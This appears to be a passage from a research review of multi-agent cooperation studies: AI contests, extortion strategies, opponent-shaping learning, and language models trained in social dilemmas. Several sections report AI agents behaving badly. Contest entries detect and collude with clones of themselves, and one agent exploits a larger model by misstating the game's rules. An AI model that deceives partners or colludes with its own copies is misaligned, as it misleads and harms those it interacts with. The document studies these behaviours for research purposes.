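| Recognizer | 3.57 (0.43) | 2.43 (1) | 5 (2.57) | 1.4 (2.7) | 3.10 (1.68) |

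The recognizer has the highest average score, even though it does badly among the reciprocators. The strangers do no better with it than with constant defectors. In the two scenarios with a focal majority, the recognizer loses nothing by mistreating the strangers, because none of them can hurt it enough to matter.

A contest like this one also makes recognition unusually valuable, because all the focal players in a game come from the same team. The designers know that any allies their agent has will run the same code. Keeping the strangers' behavior secret prevents a team from learning a specific counter to each of them, but the team can still write "defect against anyone who doesn't give the signal" without knowing anything about them.

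More scenarios with reciprocating visitors would make the recognizer less attractive. If the last column counted twice, tit-for-tat would average 2.88 and the recognizer 2.76. The contest did include bots that retaliate permanently after one, two or three defections, but the rookie team concluded that these bots encouraged defection. The team doesn't explain why, but selfish agents in the original Melting Pot study seem to have exploited such bots before they retaliated.

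### Did prosocial ability predict rank?

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalyzed the contest to find out which abilities the entries had. The organizers had labeled each of the 51 held-out scenarios with the demands it made on an agent, from a list of 16. Tešić and colleagues dropped duplicates and any demand that wasn't associated with lower scores, which left seven: dealing with prosocial newcomers, being a visitor, acting under time pressure, following conventions, teaching, forgiving and reciprocating.

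For each entry, their model estimates an ability θ between 0 and 1 for each demand. It also estimates a base chance ρ, which stands in for θ wherever a demand is absent. The predicted score for a scenario is the product of seven factors:

predicted score = f₁ × f₂ × … × f₇, where fⱼ = θⱼ if demand j is present and ρ if it is absent

The winner's top-scoring entry had an estimated base chance of 0.84, a visitor ability of 0.97 and a reciprocity ability of 0.42. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, the model predicts a score of 0.84 to the seventh power, or about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prediction falls to about 0.14 if the only demand is reciprocity, and rises to about 0.33 if the only demand is that the agent be a visitor. Fitting the model means finding the abilities that best explain the observed scores.

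Prosocial abilities did not consistently predict rank. One entry from a lower-placed team had a reciprocity ability of 0.83, twice the winner's, but a visitor ability of only 0.52. Some lower-scoring entries also did better at following conventions and dealing with prosocial newcomers. The entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or handling time pressure, perhaps because few scenarios required these abilities.

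The high-scoring entries had higher base chances, so they did especially well where the scenario made no prosocial demands. Tešić and colleagues think that these teams, including some that used learning, may have specialized in situations where cooperation had no advantage. That is plausible, but the model's structure weakens the evidence. Most demands are absent from most scenarios, so ρ appears several times in nearly every prediction, and an entry with a higher average score will tend to get a higher ρ whatever the reason for its success. Small differences in ρ also have a large effect, since raising it from 0.81 to 0.84 increases the predicted score by almost 30% when no demands are present.

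The abilities come only from focal returns, so a high visitor ability could reflect either fitting in with strangers or exploiting them. A low reciprocity ability is easier to interpret for the winner, because its code for the prisoner's dilemma has no rule for reciprocating. In an earlier analysis, Trivedi and colleagues also found that the winner had one of the weakest profiles in that game.

### Language-model agents in the Concordia contest

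The successor contest, in 2024, replaced grid worlds with Concordia, a text-based simulation in which agents describe their intended actions in ordinary language and another language model, the game master, decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted final agents.

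Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams submitted only the scaffolding, the code that stores memories, does calculations and determines what to ask the model. The contest therefore didn't test agents that had learned to cooperate by playing with varied partners. Secret AIgent came closest to using training, since its designers used an evolutionary search to choose the personality traits in its instructions. The other entries relied on prompts and program logic, such as assigning a loss score to each option or asking the model to infer what the other characters wanted.

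The five games again mix common and conflicting interests:

| Game | Situation |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play a prisoner's dilemma, chicken or stag hunt |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favorite pubs try to end up in the same one |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose between striking for higher wages and earning a day's pay |
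| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own people satisfied |

The final test had 14 held-out scenarios, with new times, places and numbers of players. The hidden characters followed familiar human patterns, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. As in Melting Pot, the agents under test were sometimes the majority and sometimes a lone visitor. Most populations offered opportunities to cooperate, but the organizers included some uncooperative ones to check whether agents could adapt.

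Smith and colleagues still scored agents on their individual returns, but they designed the games so that defecting usually lowered those returns, even if it was tempting in the short run. This addresses the previous year's problem by changing the games' incentives rather than the scoring. It works only to the extent that defecting does lower returns, and the test scenarios still let agents exploit characters who behaved irrationally.

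### Where the agents fell short

The average score was 0.43, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each scenario. Scores varied widely between scenarios, and in one the average was close to 0.9. Only five entries did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent.

Before the contest, the organizers tagged each game with the abilities they expected it to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in games tagged with persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior. Persuasion most distinguished the best agents from the baseline. The lowest-scoring agents were notably weak at discouraging antisocial behavior, for example by punishing players who don't cooperate. Such agents might be easy to exploit, though the contest didn't measure exploitability directly.

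With only five games, it is hard to isolate the effect of any one ability. Every game except Haggling has the persuasion tag, so the apparent difficulty of persuasion could partly reflect other differences between Haggling and the rest. Only Reality Show has the convention-following tag, and only Pub Coordination has the coordination tag.

The five highest-rated entries and the baseline then played one another. The organizers rated them with Elo, a system designed for chess in which a player gains points for each win, and more for beating a strong opponent. The two sets of ratings come from different pools, so only the order within each column is comparable.

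| Agent | Approach | Rating with hidden characters | Rating in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | Chooses a personality to counter its opponents | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | Infers how the situation works, then asks for game-theoretic advice | 1577 | 1538 |
| super_agent | Reasons about other characters' minds and avoids risk | 1566 | 1476 |
| cgcal | Looks for common ground while keeping track of its own profit | 1564 | 1561 |
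| Loss-aversion agent | Picks the option with the lowest expected loss | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent | Baseline | 1477 | 1459 |

MegaMind fell from first place in the first round to last in the final, below the baseline, while cgcal rose from fourth to first. Some of this change could be due to chance. The top five were within 26 points of each other in the first round, and under the usual Elo formula a 26-point lead means winning about 54% of the time. In the final, cgcal's 128-point lead over MegaMind corresponds to a win rate of about 68%. Three alternative ranking methods produced the same top three finalists but placed MegaMind fourth.

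The change of partners may also have mattered. An agent that chooses a personality to counter its opponents could do well against characters with fixed habits but badly against agents that adapt to it. An agent that looks for common ground may depend less on what the others are like. Nobody tested this explanation, but a high rating with one set of unfamiliar partners didn't guarantee a high rating with another, even in the same games.

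Two teams tried the in-group approach that had worked well in Melting Pot. Secret AIgent tries to detect clones of itself and cooperate with them, and Sherlock looks for potential colluders and changes its strategy depending on whether it finds any. They finished 20th and 23rd of 26 in the first round, both below the baseline. Recognition may have been less useful in games that reward cooperation with everyone. Recognizing a clone in conversation is also harder than checking for a beam fired on cue, and either agent may have had other weaknesses.

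Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that the teams had fitted their scaffolding too closely to the public scenarios, so the low scores may not reflect a limit on how well language models can cooperate. The model, Gemma 2, also contributed to the low scores. It sometimes produced irrelevant text, and participants often found that their agent's actions didn't match what it had said. Gemma 2 was small even by 2024 standards and was the only model tested, so the results can't show how the same scaffolding would perform with a stronger one.

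## Mixed training pools and cooperation through mutual extortion

Few contest entries had trained with a varied pool of capable partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents with a varied pool. The agents learned to cooperate with one another in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, although each learned only from its own reward. In the same game, the best-response agents trained with partners of varied social preferences had learned to defect against everyone.

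In this version, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and its partner gains 2. Two cooperators therefore score 1 each and two defectors score 0, while a lone defector scores 2 and a lone cooperator scores -1. Each game lasts 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues consider long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no fixed end.

Each learner plays half its games with another learner and half with a fixed strategy drawn at random. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each probability can take any value from 0 to 1. The learner is not told who its partner is, but its network remembers the game so far.

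Most of these fixed strategies are easy to exploit. On average they cooperate half the time, so constant defection against them earns about 1 point a round, as much as mutual cooperation would, while constant cooperation earns about 0. Over a long game, constant cooperation earns more than constant defection against only about 7% of them. Training against the fixed half of the pool therefore doesn't encourage cooperation, so the result still needs to be explained.

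Weis and colleagues used two learning algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method, makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. Predictive policy improvement (PPI), which they developed, trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward, and uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead and estimate the value Q of each action. The agent chooses an action with probability proportional to p × exp(βQ), where p is the network's predicted probability that the agent will choose that action and β is a constant. In PPI, p comes from the agent's own past play, whereas Diplodocus, the Diplomacy agent, uses the same kind of formula with p taken from human play.

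### Removing the pool or naming the partner

Both algorithms gave the same pattern over ten random seeds.

| Training partners | Does the agent know who its partner is? | Outcome between learners |
|---|---|---|
| Learners and random fixed strategies | No | Cooperation |
| Learners and random fixed strategies | Yes | Defection |
| One other learner only | Not applicable | Defection |

In the second row, the agent received the fixed partner's probabilities, or a signal that it was facing a learner, so it no longer had to infer its partner's strategy from the partner's moves. Weis and colleagues conclude that this inference is critical to cooperation. This information also splits training into two separate problems. Training against other learners then closely resembles the third row, so it makes sense that both rows end in defection.

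The A2C experiment isolates the effect of removing the fixed partners better than the PPI experiment does. PPI normally begins by learning to predict 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed partners, they also replaced those games with random moves, so either change could have affected the PPI results. The A2C results have a different weakness, because they come from the best settings found in a search for each experiment.

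### An unfair version of tit-for-tat

The proposed explanation depends on extortion. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can enforce an unfair share of the gains with a simple rule. For the payoffs used here, one such rule is to cooperate 60% of the time after the partner cooperates and never after the partner defects. Over a long game, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

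| Partner | Extorter earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Cooperates half the time | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 0 | 0 |

Each time the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 point and gets back 2 points with probability 0.6, for an average net gain of 0.2. The extorter gets 2 points and gives up 1 with the same probability, for an average net gain of 1.4. Whatever the partner does, the extorter earns seven times as much. A partner that maximizes only its own payoff still does best by always cooperating, since 0.2 is more than 0. Press and Dyson likewise conclude that an evolving player's best response is to give in.

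In their example, which uses Axelrod's payoffs, the extorter gains three times as much above the mutual-defection payoff as its partner does. If the partner always cooperates, the extorter earns about 3.7 a round and the partner about 1.9, whereas each would earn 3 if both cooperated. The Aperiodical, a mathematics news site, points out that two players who both use the strategy get stuck in mutual defection. An extortionate strategy often got stuck the same way in Knight and colleagues' tournament. According to *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), extortion also fares poorly in large evolving populations.

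By the first section's measure of exploitability, the partner that gives in isn't exploited, because it earns 0.2 and could guarantee itself only 0 by defecting. It loses only relative to the 1 point it would have earned from fair cooperation, much like the flexible bargainers who accepted a stubborn partner's terms.

### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues tested their explanation by building it up in stages.

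1. They trained an agent only with random fixed strategies. Within a single game, it learned to work out how its partner was playing and to switch to the best response. This is called in-context learning, because the agent adapts through its memory of the game while its network's weights stay the same.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, steering its adaptation so that it cooperated on unfair terms.
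3. They took two extorters from the second stage and trained them against each other. Both became more cooperative, within each game and over the course of training.

The PPI and A2C extorters differed a good deal, and "extortion" describes the PPI result better. The PPI extorter earned about 0.9 points a round, slightly less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The A2C extorter earned about 1.25, which under these payoffs leaves its partner at most 0.5. Its behavior over a game was also irregular, and Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a complicated weakness in the frozen agent.

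Two extorters with fixed strategies fail to cooperate, but the two in the last stage can reach cooperation because they keep learning. Suppose each returns its partner's cooperation 60% of the time. If either cooperates once more than usual, it loses 1 point and gets back 1.2 on average, so each has an incentive to cooperate more often. As both return cooperation more reliably, this incentive grows, and they approach ordinary tit-for-tat. If each returned cooperation less than half the time, cooperating more would lower its score, and both would drift towards defection.

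In the experiment, PPI pairs reached cooperation. A2C pairs moved towards it at first, but with some seeds they fell back to mutual defection, so extorters that train together can still end up defecting. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

In the mixed pool, three effects must occur at once. Random strategies keep rewarding an agent for adapting to its partner, this adaptability lets other learners extort it, and the learners' attempts to extort one another push them towards cooperation. A snapshot from early in mixed training supports this account. Agents from both algorithms tried to extort each other at the start of a game, and cooperation then increased.

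Part of the result might have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve extortion. An agent that has learned to recognize reciprocators should cooperate with them, so two agents that each respond to the other's cooperation might settle on cooperating. This explanation also fits the defection that followed when Weis and colleagues removed the pool or named the partner, because it too requires agents to infer their partner's strategy. The staged experiments show that extortion can lead to cooperation, but they don't show how much of the cooperation in the mixed pool arose that way.

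### Where the idea came from

The idea of shaping a partner's learning goes back to LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An ordinary learner improves its reward against the partner's current policy, while a LOLA learner improves the reward it would get after the partner's next learning step, taking into account how its own policy affects that step. Stastny and colleagues later used LOLA in their bargaining games.

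The unfair tit-for-tat shows what this changes. Let r be how often the agent returns its partner's cooperation, and y how often the partner cooperates. The agent earns (2 − r)y a round and the partner earns (2r − 1)y. An ordinary learner always gains by lowering r, because returning cooperation costs it y. LOLA adds a second term:

change in r ∝ −y + η × (2 − r) × 2

Here η is the size of the partner's learning step, 2 − r is how much the agent gains as the partner cooperates more, and the final 2 is how much a higher r increases the partner's incentive to cooperate. With r = 0.5, y = 0.2 and η = 0.1, the first term is −0.2 and the second is 0.3, so the LOLA agent raises r where an ordinary learner would lower it.

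In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, two ordinary learners ended up defecting, while two LOLA learners learned something close to tit-for-tat. LOLA also had the highest average return in a tournament of learning algorithms. However, it must know its partner's policy parameters or estimate them from behavior. It also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls such agents "arrogant" because each is built to shape the other without accounting for being shaped itself. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) likewise attributes LOLA's failures to agents pressing ahead and expecting their partners to comply. Later shaping methods include Advantage Alignment, which researchers have applied to language models.

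The link between extortion and cooperation comes from *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), which used two kinds of learner with the same payoffs. Naive learners update their policies after every batch of games. Learning-aware agents update less often and remember several batches, so they can observe how a naive partner changes and learn to influence it.

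Learning-aware agents trained with naive ones learned to extort them, even when they started out always defecting. When two of these extorters trained together, they became cooperative. A mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate, but a group of only learning-aware agents kept defecting. Without partners that visibly learned from game to game, these agents could not discover that reciprocating could change a partner's behavior.

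Meulemans and colleagues also explain why LOLA sometimes fails. When LOLA looks only a few learning steps ahead, its simulated partner stays close to the real one, which is itself trying to extort, and the two agents learn to cooperate. With 20 steps, the simulated partner drifts far from the real one and becomes easy to extort. Each agent then keeps trying to extort a real partner that won't give in, and both earn little. To confirm this, the researchers froze one of these policies and trained a new naive learner against it, and the learner was drawn into unfair cooperation. Results improved when they added an ordinary learning term, which improves each agent's reward against its real partner's current policy.

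Weis and colleagues replace the naive learners with agents that adapt within a single game. Each agent can be extorted because its memory adapts quickly, and it also learns to extort through slower changes to its weights. This works with ordinary reinforcement learning and doesn't require separate kinds of learner.

Meulemans and colleagues' work shows more clearly than the newer study how such agents treat weaker partners. In one experiment, agents with long memories trained in a mixed group of learning-aware and naive agents without being told which were which. The same agents cooperated with other learning-aware agents and extorted the naive ones. Agents trained only with naive partners defected little at first and exploited those partners towards the end.

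A similar division appeared in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of the river-cleaning game. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly with each other and rarely fired the beam that freezes the other player. When a learning-aware agent played with a naive one, the naive agent did significantly more of the cleaning. But naive agents still earned more with learning-aware partners than with agents trained by rival methods, because the river was cleaner and the players fought less.

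### Tests that the final agents have not faced

Weis and colleagues report how cooperation developed during training among agents from the mixed pool, along with the early snapshot, but they report no test of the finished agents with held-out partners. The intermediate agent from the first stage played against particular fixed strategies, but it was built to be extortable, and its results don't apply to the final agent.

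No reported test pairs the agents with an unconditional cooperator. Training rewards an agent for defecting against such a partner, since the agent gets 2 points a round while the partner loses 1. The snapshot also shows a high rate of defection against fixed strategies that don't resemble tit-for-tat. The finished agents would therefore probably exploit a partner who never retaliates, as the prober does in the earlier calculation for a mixed pool.

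The published results also don't include a test with a fixed extorter, one whose policy is frozen. The agents learned to cooperate with extorters that were still learning and could become fairer. Against a fixed extorter, an agent trained to maximize its own reward gains by accepting 0.2 a round instead of 0. Refusing that gain to hold out for a fair share only makes sense if the partner can change. Mutual extortion may still teach agents to resist, but the published results don't show whether it does.

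The third gap is cross-play. Ten seeds would have supplied separately trained learners for each algorithm, but the paper reports no games between them. They might well cooperate, since Stastny and colleagues' separately trained agents typically did so in the prisoner's dilemma. But the evolved strategies TF1 and TF2 cooperated with their own copies and not with each other. Agents that start a game by testing or extorting their partner could misread an unfamiliar partner's opening moves in the same way. Pairing a PPI agent with an A2C agent would be an even harder test, because the two algorithms had produced such different extorters.

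The paper's theory doesn't fill these gaps. It proves that, under certain assumptions, PPI training has stable points where each agent's network predicts the games about as well as it can. If the predictions are perfect, each agent's policy can also be a best response to what its network predicts. But a network can predict the games that occur perfectly and still be wrong about moves that nobody makes. Two agents that always defect could go on doing so because their networks wrongly predict that cooperating would achieve nothing. The theory therefore allows for cooperation but doesn't show that training leads to it.

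Weis and colleagues' experiments also all use the same game, which has two players, two actions and no noise. Cooperation in that game is a single labelled move, and an agent sees immediately whether its partner has made it. In most of the Melting Pot games, an agent would first have to infer a stranger's intentions from its movements.

### Inferring a partner's goals explicitly

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built that inference into the agent in *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning*. Their method, HOP, starts with a list of possible goals, such as hunting stags or hares, and keeps an estimate of how likely each partner is to be pursuing each one.

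HOP updates its estimate of a partner's goal during a game as the partner moves. Suppose HOP gives a partner an 80% chance of hunting stags, and the partner takes a step that stag hunters take 10% of the time and hare hunters 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to 40%. Between games, HOP also updates its starting estimate, with a weight of 0.95 on the old value and 0.05 on the goal it has just observed. If it starts at 90% and the partner always hunts hares, the estimate drops below 50% after 12 games. To choose a move, HOP repeatedly draws a likely set of goals for its partners, simulates the game with them, and favors the action that does best on average.

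Huang and colleagues trained each method in self-play in three four-player games. They then placed one agent with three unfamiliar co-players for 2,400 steps and scored it on its own reward over the last 600. Agents could keep learning during this period, unlike in Melting Pot. In the two stag hunts, players share 10 points for a stag or earn 1 for a hare. In the snowdrift game, a kind of chicken, each cleared drift gives everyone 6 points, and those who clear it split a loss of 4.

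In the table, 1 is the reward of a selfish agent trained at length with those co-players, and 0 is the lowest reward among the other methods and random play. "No goals" is a version of HOP that predicts partners' moves directly.

| Game | Three co-players | HOP | No goals | LOLA | Selfish A3C | Prosocial A3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, one stag | Cooperators | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
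| Stag hunt, one stag | Defectors | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Stag hunt, two stags | Cooperators | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Stag hunt, two stags | Defectors | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Snowdrift | Cooperators | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Snowdrift | Defectors | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

HOP is first or tied for first in four of the six rows. With hare hunters and a single stag, it does much worse than selfish A3C. Selfish A3C had already learned to hunt hares in self-play, so it did not need to adapt, while HOP had to unlearn its expectation that others would hunt stags. In the other stag hunt, HOP's score of 0.36 with hare hunters is the best in its row but far from what longer training can achieve.

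In the snowdrift game, three cooperators clear all six drifts without help, so a selfish agent can earn the full 36 points by doing nothing. HOP's score of 0.48 with cooperators means that it cleared some drifts, which lowered its score even though it helped the others. With three defectors, a selfish agent does best by clearing every drift alone, which earns it 12 points and each defector 36. A high score with defectors therefore shows that the agent has adapted to them, but they can still free ride on it. Huang and colleagues report only the tested agent's reward, so the table doesn't show directly how its co-players fared.

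HOP also lacks the mechanism that drives cooperation in Weis and colleagues' account. When it simulates the future, each partner keeps the goal HOP has sampled for it, so HOP can't plan to change that goal by rewarding or punishing the partner. It therefore can't deliberately extort a partner or predict how reciprocating might benefit it. None of the scripted co-players reciprocated either, so the study can't show whether HOP would cooperate conditionally with a partner that did.

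## Language models trained by reinforcement learning in social dilemmas

Teams in the Concordia contest changed the code around a language model but not the model itself. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models directly in three games where interests partly conflict. Small networks trained on their own reward usually learn to defect in such games. Language models might behave differently because they have already learned much about human cooperation from text.

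Untrained models tend to cooperate. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that they cooperate at high rates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that these rates barely change with the reward for cooperating or the chance of another round. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares several open models with people. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when their partners kept changing. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen models stayed highly cooperative in both conditions, while Llama and Phi cooperated more with changing partners. A player that cooperates regardless of whether it will meet its partner again is easy to exploit.

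### Three games for language models

The first game is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. This game probably appears in the models' training data, so Piche and colleagues left out its name and called the two moves A and B.

In the second, Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players can see all the values. They simultaneously propose how many of each item to keep. If they ask for more than there is, each gets a share in proportion to its request.

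Trust-and-Split adds conversation before the two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both propose how many coins to keep, under the same rule for excessive requests. Both see the hands and the proposals before the next round.

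In Trust-and-Split, cooperating means being honest and leaving all the coins to whoever values them more. A greedy player always asks for all ten coins. The rules give the following average points per round if each player holds the winning hand half the time.

| First player | Second player | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 50 | 50 |
| Cooperates | Greedy but honest about its hand | 25 | 52.5 |
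| Cooperates | Greedy, and always believed when it lies | 0 | 55 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |

Against a cooperator, a player who is honest but greedy earns only 2.5 points more than by cooperating, while the partner loses 25. With payoffs like these, reciprocity can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least about 0.2, compared with 2/3 for Axelrod's payoffs. Piche and colleagues discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.96 per round in training, so cooperation should have been easy to sustain.

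The game also avoids the normative disagreement that Stastny and colleagues studied. Both players are equally likely to hold the winning hand, so the split with the highest total is also fair over many rounds.

### Ordinary training makes the models greedy

Piche and colleagues trained two Qwen models, a Llama and a Gemma, all small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each player learns only from its own reward. A single model played both sides, with a different prompt for each role.

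Every model became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them began with higher average rewards than mutual defection gives, then gradually fell to that level. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy play gives before becoming greedy, while Llama and Gemma started with low rewards and moved directly to greedy play. Initial cooperation was therefore clear only in the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest game. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told the truth about their hands, then both asked for all the coins.

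Training against a different model produced worse behavior. Piche and colleagues trained an agent in Trust-and-Split against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. The agent learned to exploit it, sometimes by misstating which hand beats which. In one published example, GPT-OSS-120B accepted the false claim and the proposed split, and its reasoning dealt with the arithmetic but not with whether its partner might be deceiving it.

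An agent trained against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, learned the same strategy. It began to exploit its partner after about 150 training steps, and the gap in rewards kept widening, though high costs limited this experiment to a single run. In both cases the agent exploited the model it trained against, so the experiments show that a learner can find weaknesses in these models, but not that a greedy agent would find them in a model it had not trained against.

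### An update that depends on the partner's past moves

To prevent this collapse, Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method developed with small networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024). An advantage measures how much better a move turned out than expected. Piche and colleagues estimated it for language models by comparing the rewards after a move with the average rewards in other games with the same random draws.

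The method gives each move the following credit, and training makes moves with positive credit more likely:

credit in round t = Aₜ + βγ × Bₜ × (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

Aₜ is the agent's own advantage in round t, and using it alone gives ordinary reinforcement learning. Bₜ is the partner's advantage in the same round. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done so far, with recent rounds counting most because γ is less than 1. The constant β sets the strength of the added term.

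Duque and colleagues derive this term by assuming that the partner learns to maximize its own return and chooses a move with a probability that rises exponentially with the return it expects from that move. The agent can't choose the partner's moves, but it can influence them by treating the partner well after a move that helped the agent and badly after one that hurt it. This makes the helpful moves more attractive to the partner and the harmful ones less attractive.

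Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +2 for its partner, and defecting has the opposite effects. Piche and colleagues set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.9 for this game. If the agent's advantage was +2 in the previous round and zero before that, the added term for cooperating is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × (0.9 × 2) = 1.62. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was −2 instead, the term is −1.62.

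| | Credit for cooperating | Credit for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Advantage Alignment after a good round | +1.12 | −1.12 |
| Advantage Alignment after a bad round | −2.12 | +2.12 |

Ordinary learning favors defection whatever happened before. Advantage Alignment favors cooperation after a good round and defection after a bad one, which is close to tit-for-tat.

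LOLA has the same aim, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Advantage Alignment needs little beyond what ordinary training already computes, but it also requires the partner's rewards during training. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), when there are more than two players, the credit includes one such term for each of the others.

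If the strength β is too small, the agent learns much as it would without the extra term and tends to become greedy. If β is too large, the agent can earn credit by doing badly, because a poor record multiplied by a loss for the partner gives a positive number. Piche and colleagues used the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greed, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

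### Past versions as training partners

Duque and colleagues prove that the added term has no effect, on average, when both players are at a Nash equilibrium. This keeps a cooperative equilibrium stable, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term alone does not lead two constant defectors to change. Piche and colleagues therefore consider varied partners essential to self-play in social dilemmas.

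They get this variety from a buffer of earlier versions of the agent. In each game, the partner is a saved version with probability 1/2 and the current version otherwise. Saving versions takes little storage because training changes only a small add-on to the model, about 0.1% of its parameters.

This diversity is narrow because every partner comes from the same model and training run, so the buffer contains only behavior that the run has already produced. It includes no deliberately designed reciprocators or grudge-holders and no models from other developers. By comparison, the random fixed strategies in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* cover every possible response to the previous round, though only in one small game.

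The buffer of past versions also isn't enough by itself. When Piche and colleagues kept it but removed the changed update by setting β to zero, the agents played greedily instead of learning to cooperate. This check is useful because Baker had also found it crucial to include earlier versions as partners.

### Tests of the trained agents

Piche and colleagues trained eight agents per game with Advantage Alignment, using different random seeds. The table shows the partners they tested these agents with.

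| Test partner | Met in training? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent | Yes | Near-full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma; 86% of the full-cooperation reward in Split No-Comm; high rewards in Trust-and-Split |
| Scripted cooperator (first two games) | No | The agent cooperates |
| Scripted defector (first two games) | No | The agent loses slightly, mainly at the start |
| Greedy agents from ordinary training (Trust-and-Split) | No | The agent almost always defects |
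| Cooperative agents trained on summed rewards (Trust-and-Split) | No | The agent cooperates |
| New learner trained against the frozen agent | No | The learner fails to exploit the agent and learns to cooperate |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, which loses to a constant defector only in the first round.

Under the rules of Split No-Comm, two greedy players already get about 65% of the full-cooperation reward, so the agents that reached 86% gained only about three-fifths of what cooperation could add. Piche and colleagues first described the agents' strategy in this game as close to Grudger's, but in an example from the revised paper, an agent defects for two rounds after a betrayal and then resumes cooperating.

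The result with scripted cooperators is unusual for agents trained without a shared reward. A purely selfish agent would exploit such a partner in the prisoner's dilemma. Advantage Alignment may prevent this exploitation because it assumes that every partner is learning. After a good round, it penalizes a move that hurts the partner, even if that partner would never retaliate.

The agents trained on summed rewards did not reciprocate. They earned the maximum possible with one another in Trust-and-Split, but greedy agents easily exploited them. Cooperating with a greedy player still raises the summed reward, because a cooperator and an honest greedy player earn more between them (77.5 points a round) than two greedy players do (55). Melting Pot's prosocial agents had the same weakness in the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason. Duque and colleagues also found this pattern in small networks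 trained on summed rewards in an earlier version of the splitting game, whereas their Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with one another and resisted constant defectors.

Greedy agents that tell the truth about their hands are a fairly mild test of exploitability. An unconditional cooperator earns 25 points a round with them, only 2.5 less than it could guarantee by always asking for every coin. With a partner whose lies it always believed, the shortfall would be 27.5 points. The learner trained against the frozen agent is a harder test because it can learn to exploit any weakness, including a willingness to believe lies. The same kind of learner had exploited GPT-5 nano, but here cooperation was the only way it found to raise its reward.

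That test doesn't cover partners from other model families. Piche and colleagues report no games between the Advantage Alignment agents and GPT-OSS-120B, so it isn't clear whether the agents could reach an agreement with a model that phrases its offers differently. The agents coped with different ways of describing a hand in Trust-and-Split, but the evidence for this comes from informal conversations with them.

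Training also failed in some runs. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight agents ended up always defecting. In Split No-Comm, two stayed at the greedy level and a third finished slightly below the maximum. These three probably account for much of the missing 14%. In the prisoner's dilemma, one run was unstable. Piche and colleagues attribute the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities used to generate text and those used in training, which damaged the updates until some agents no longer followed the required format.

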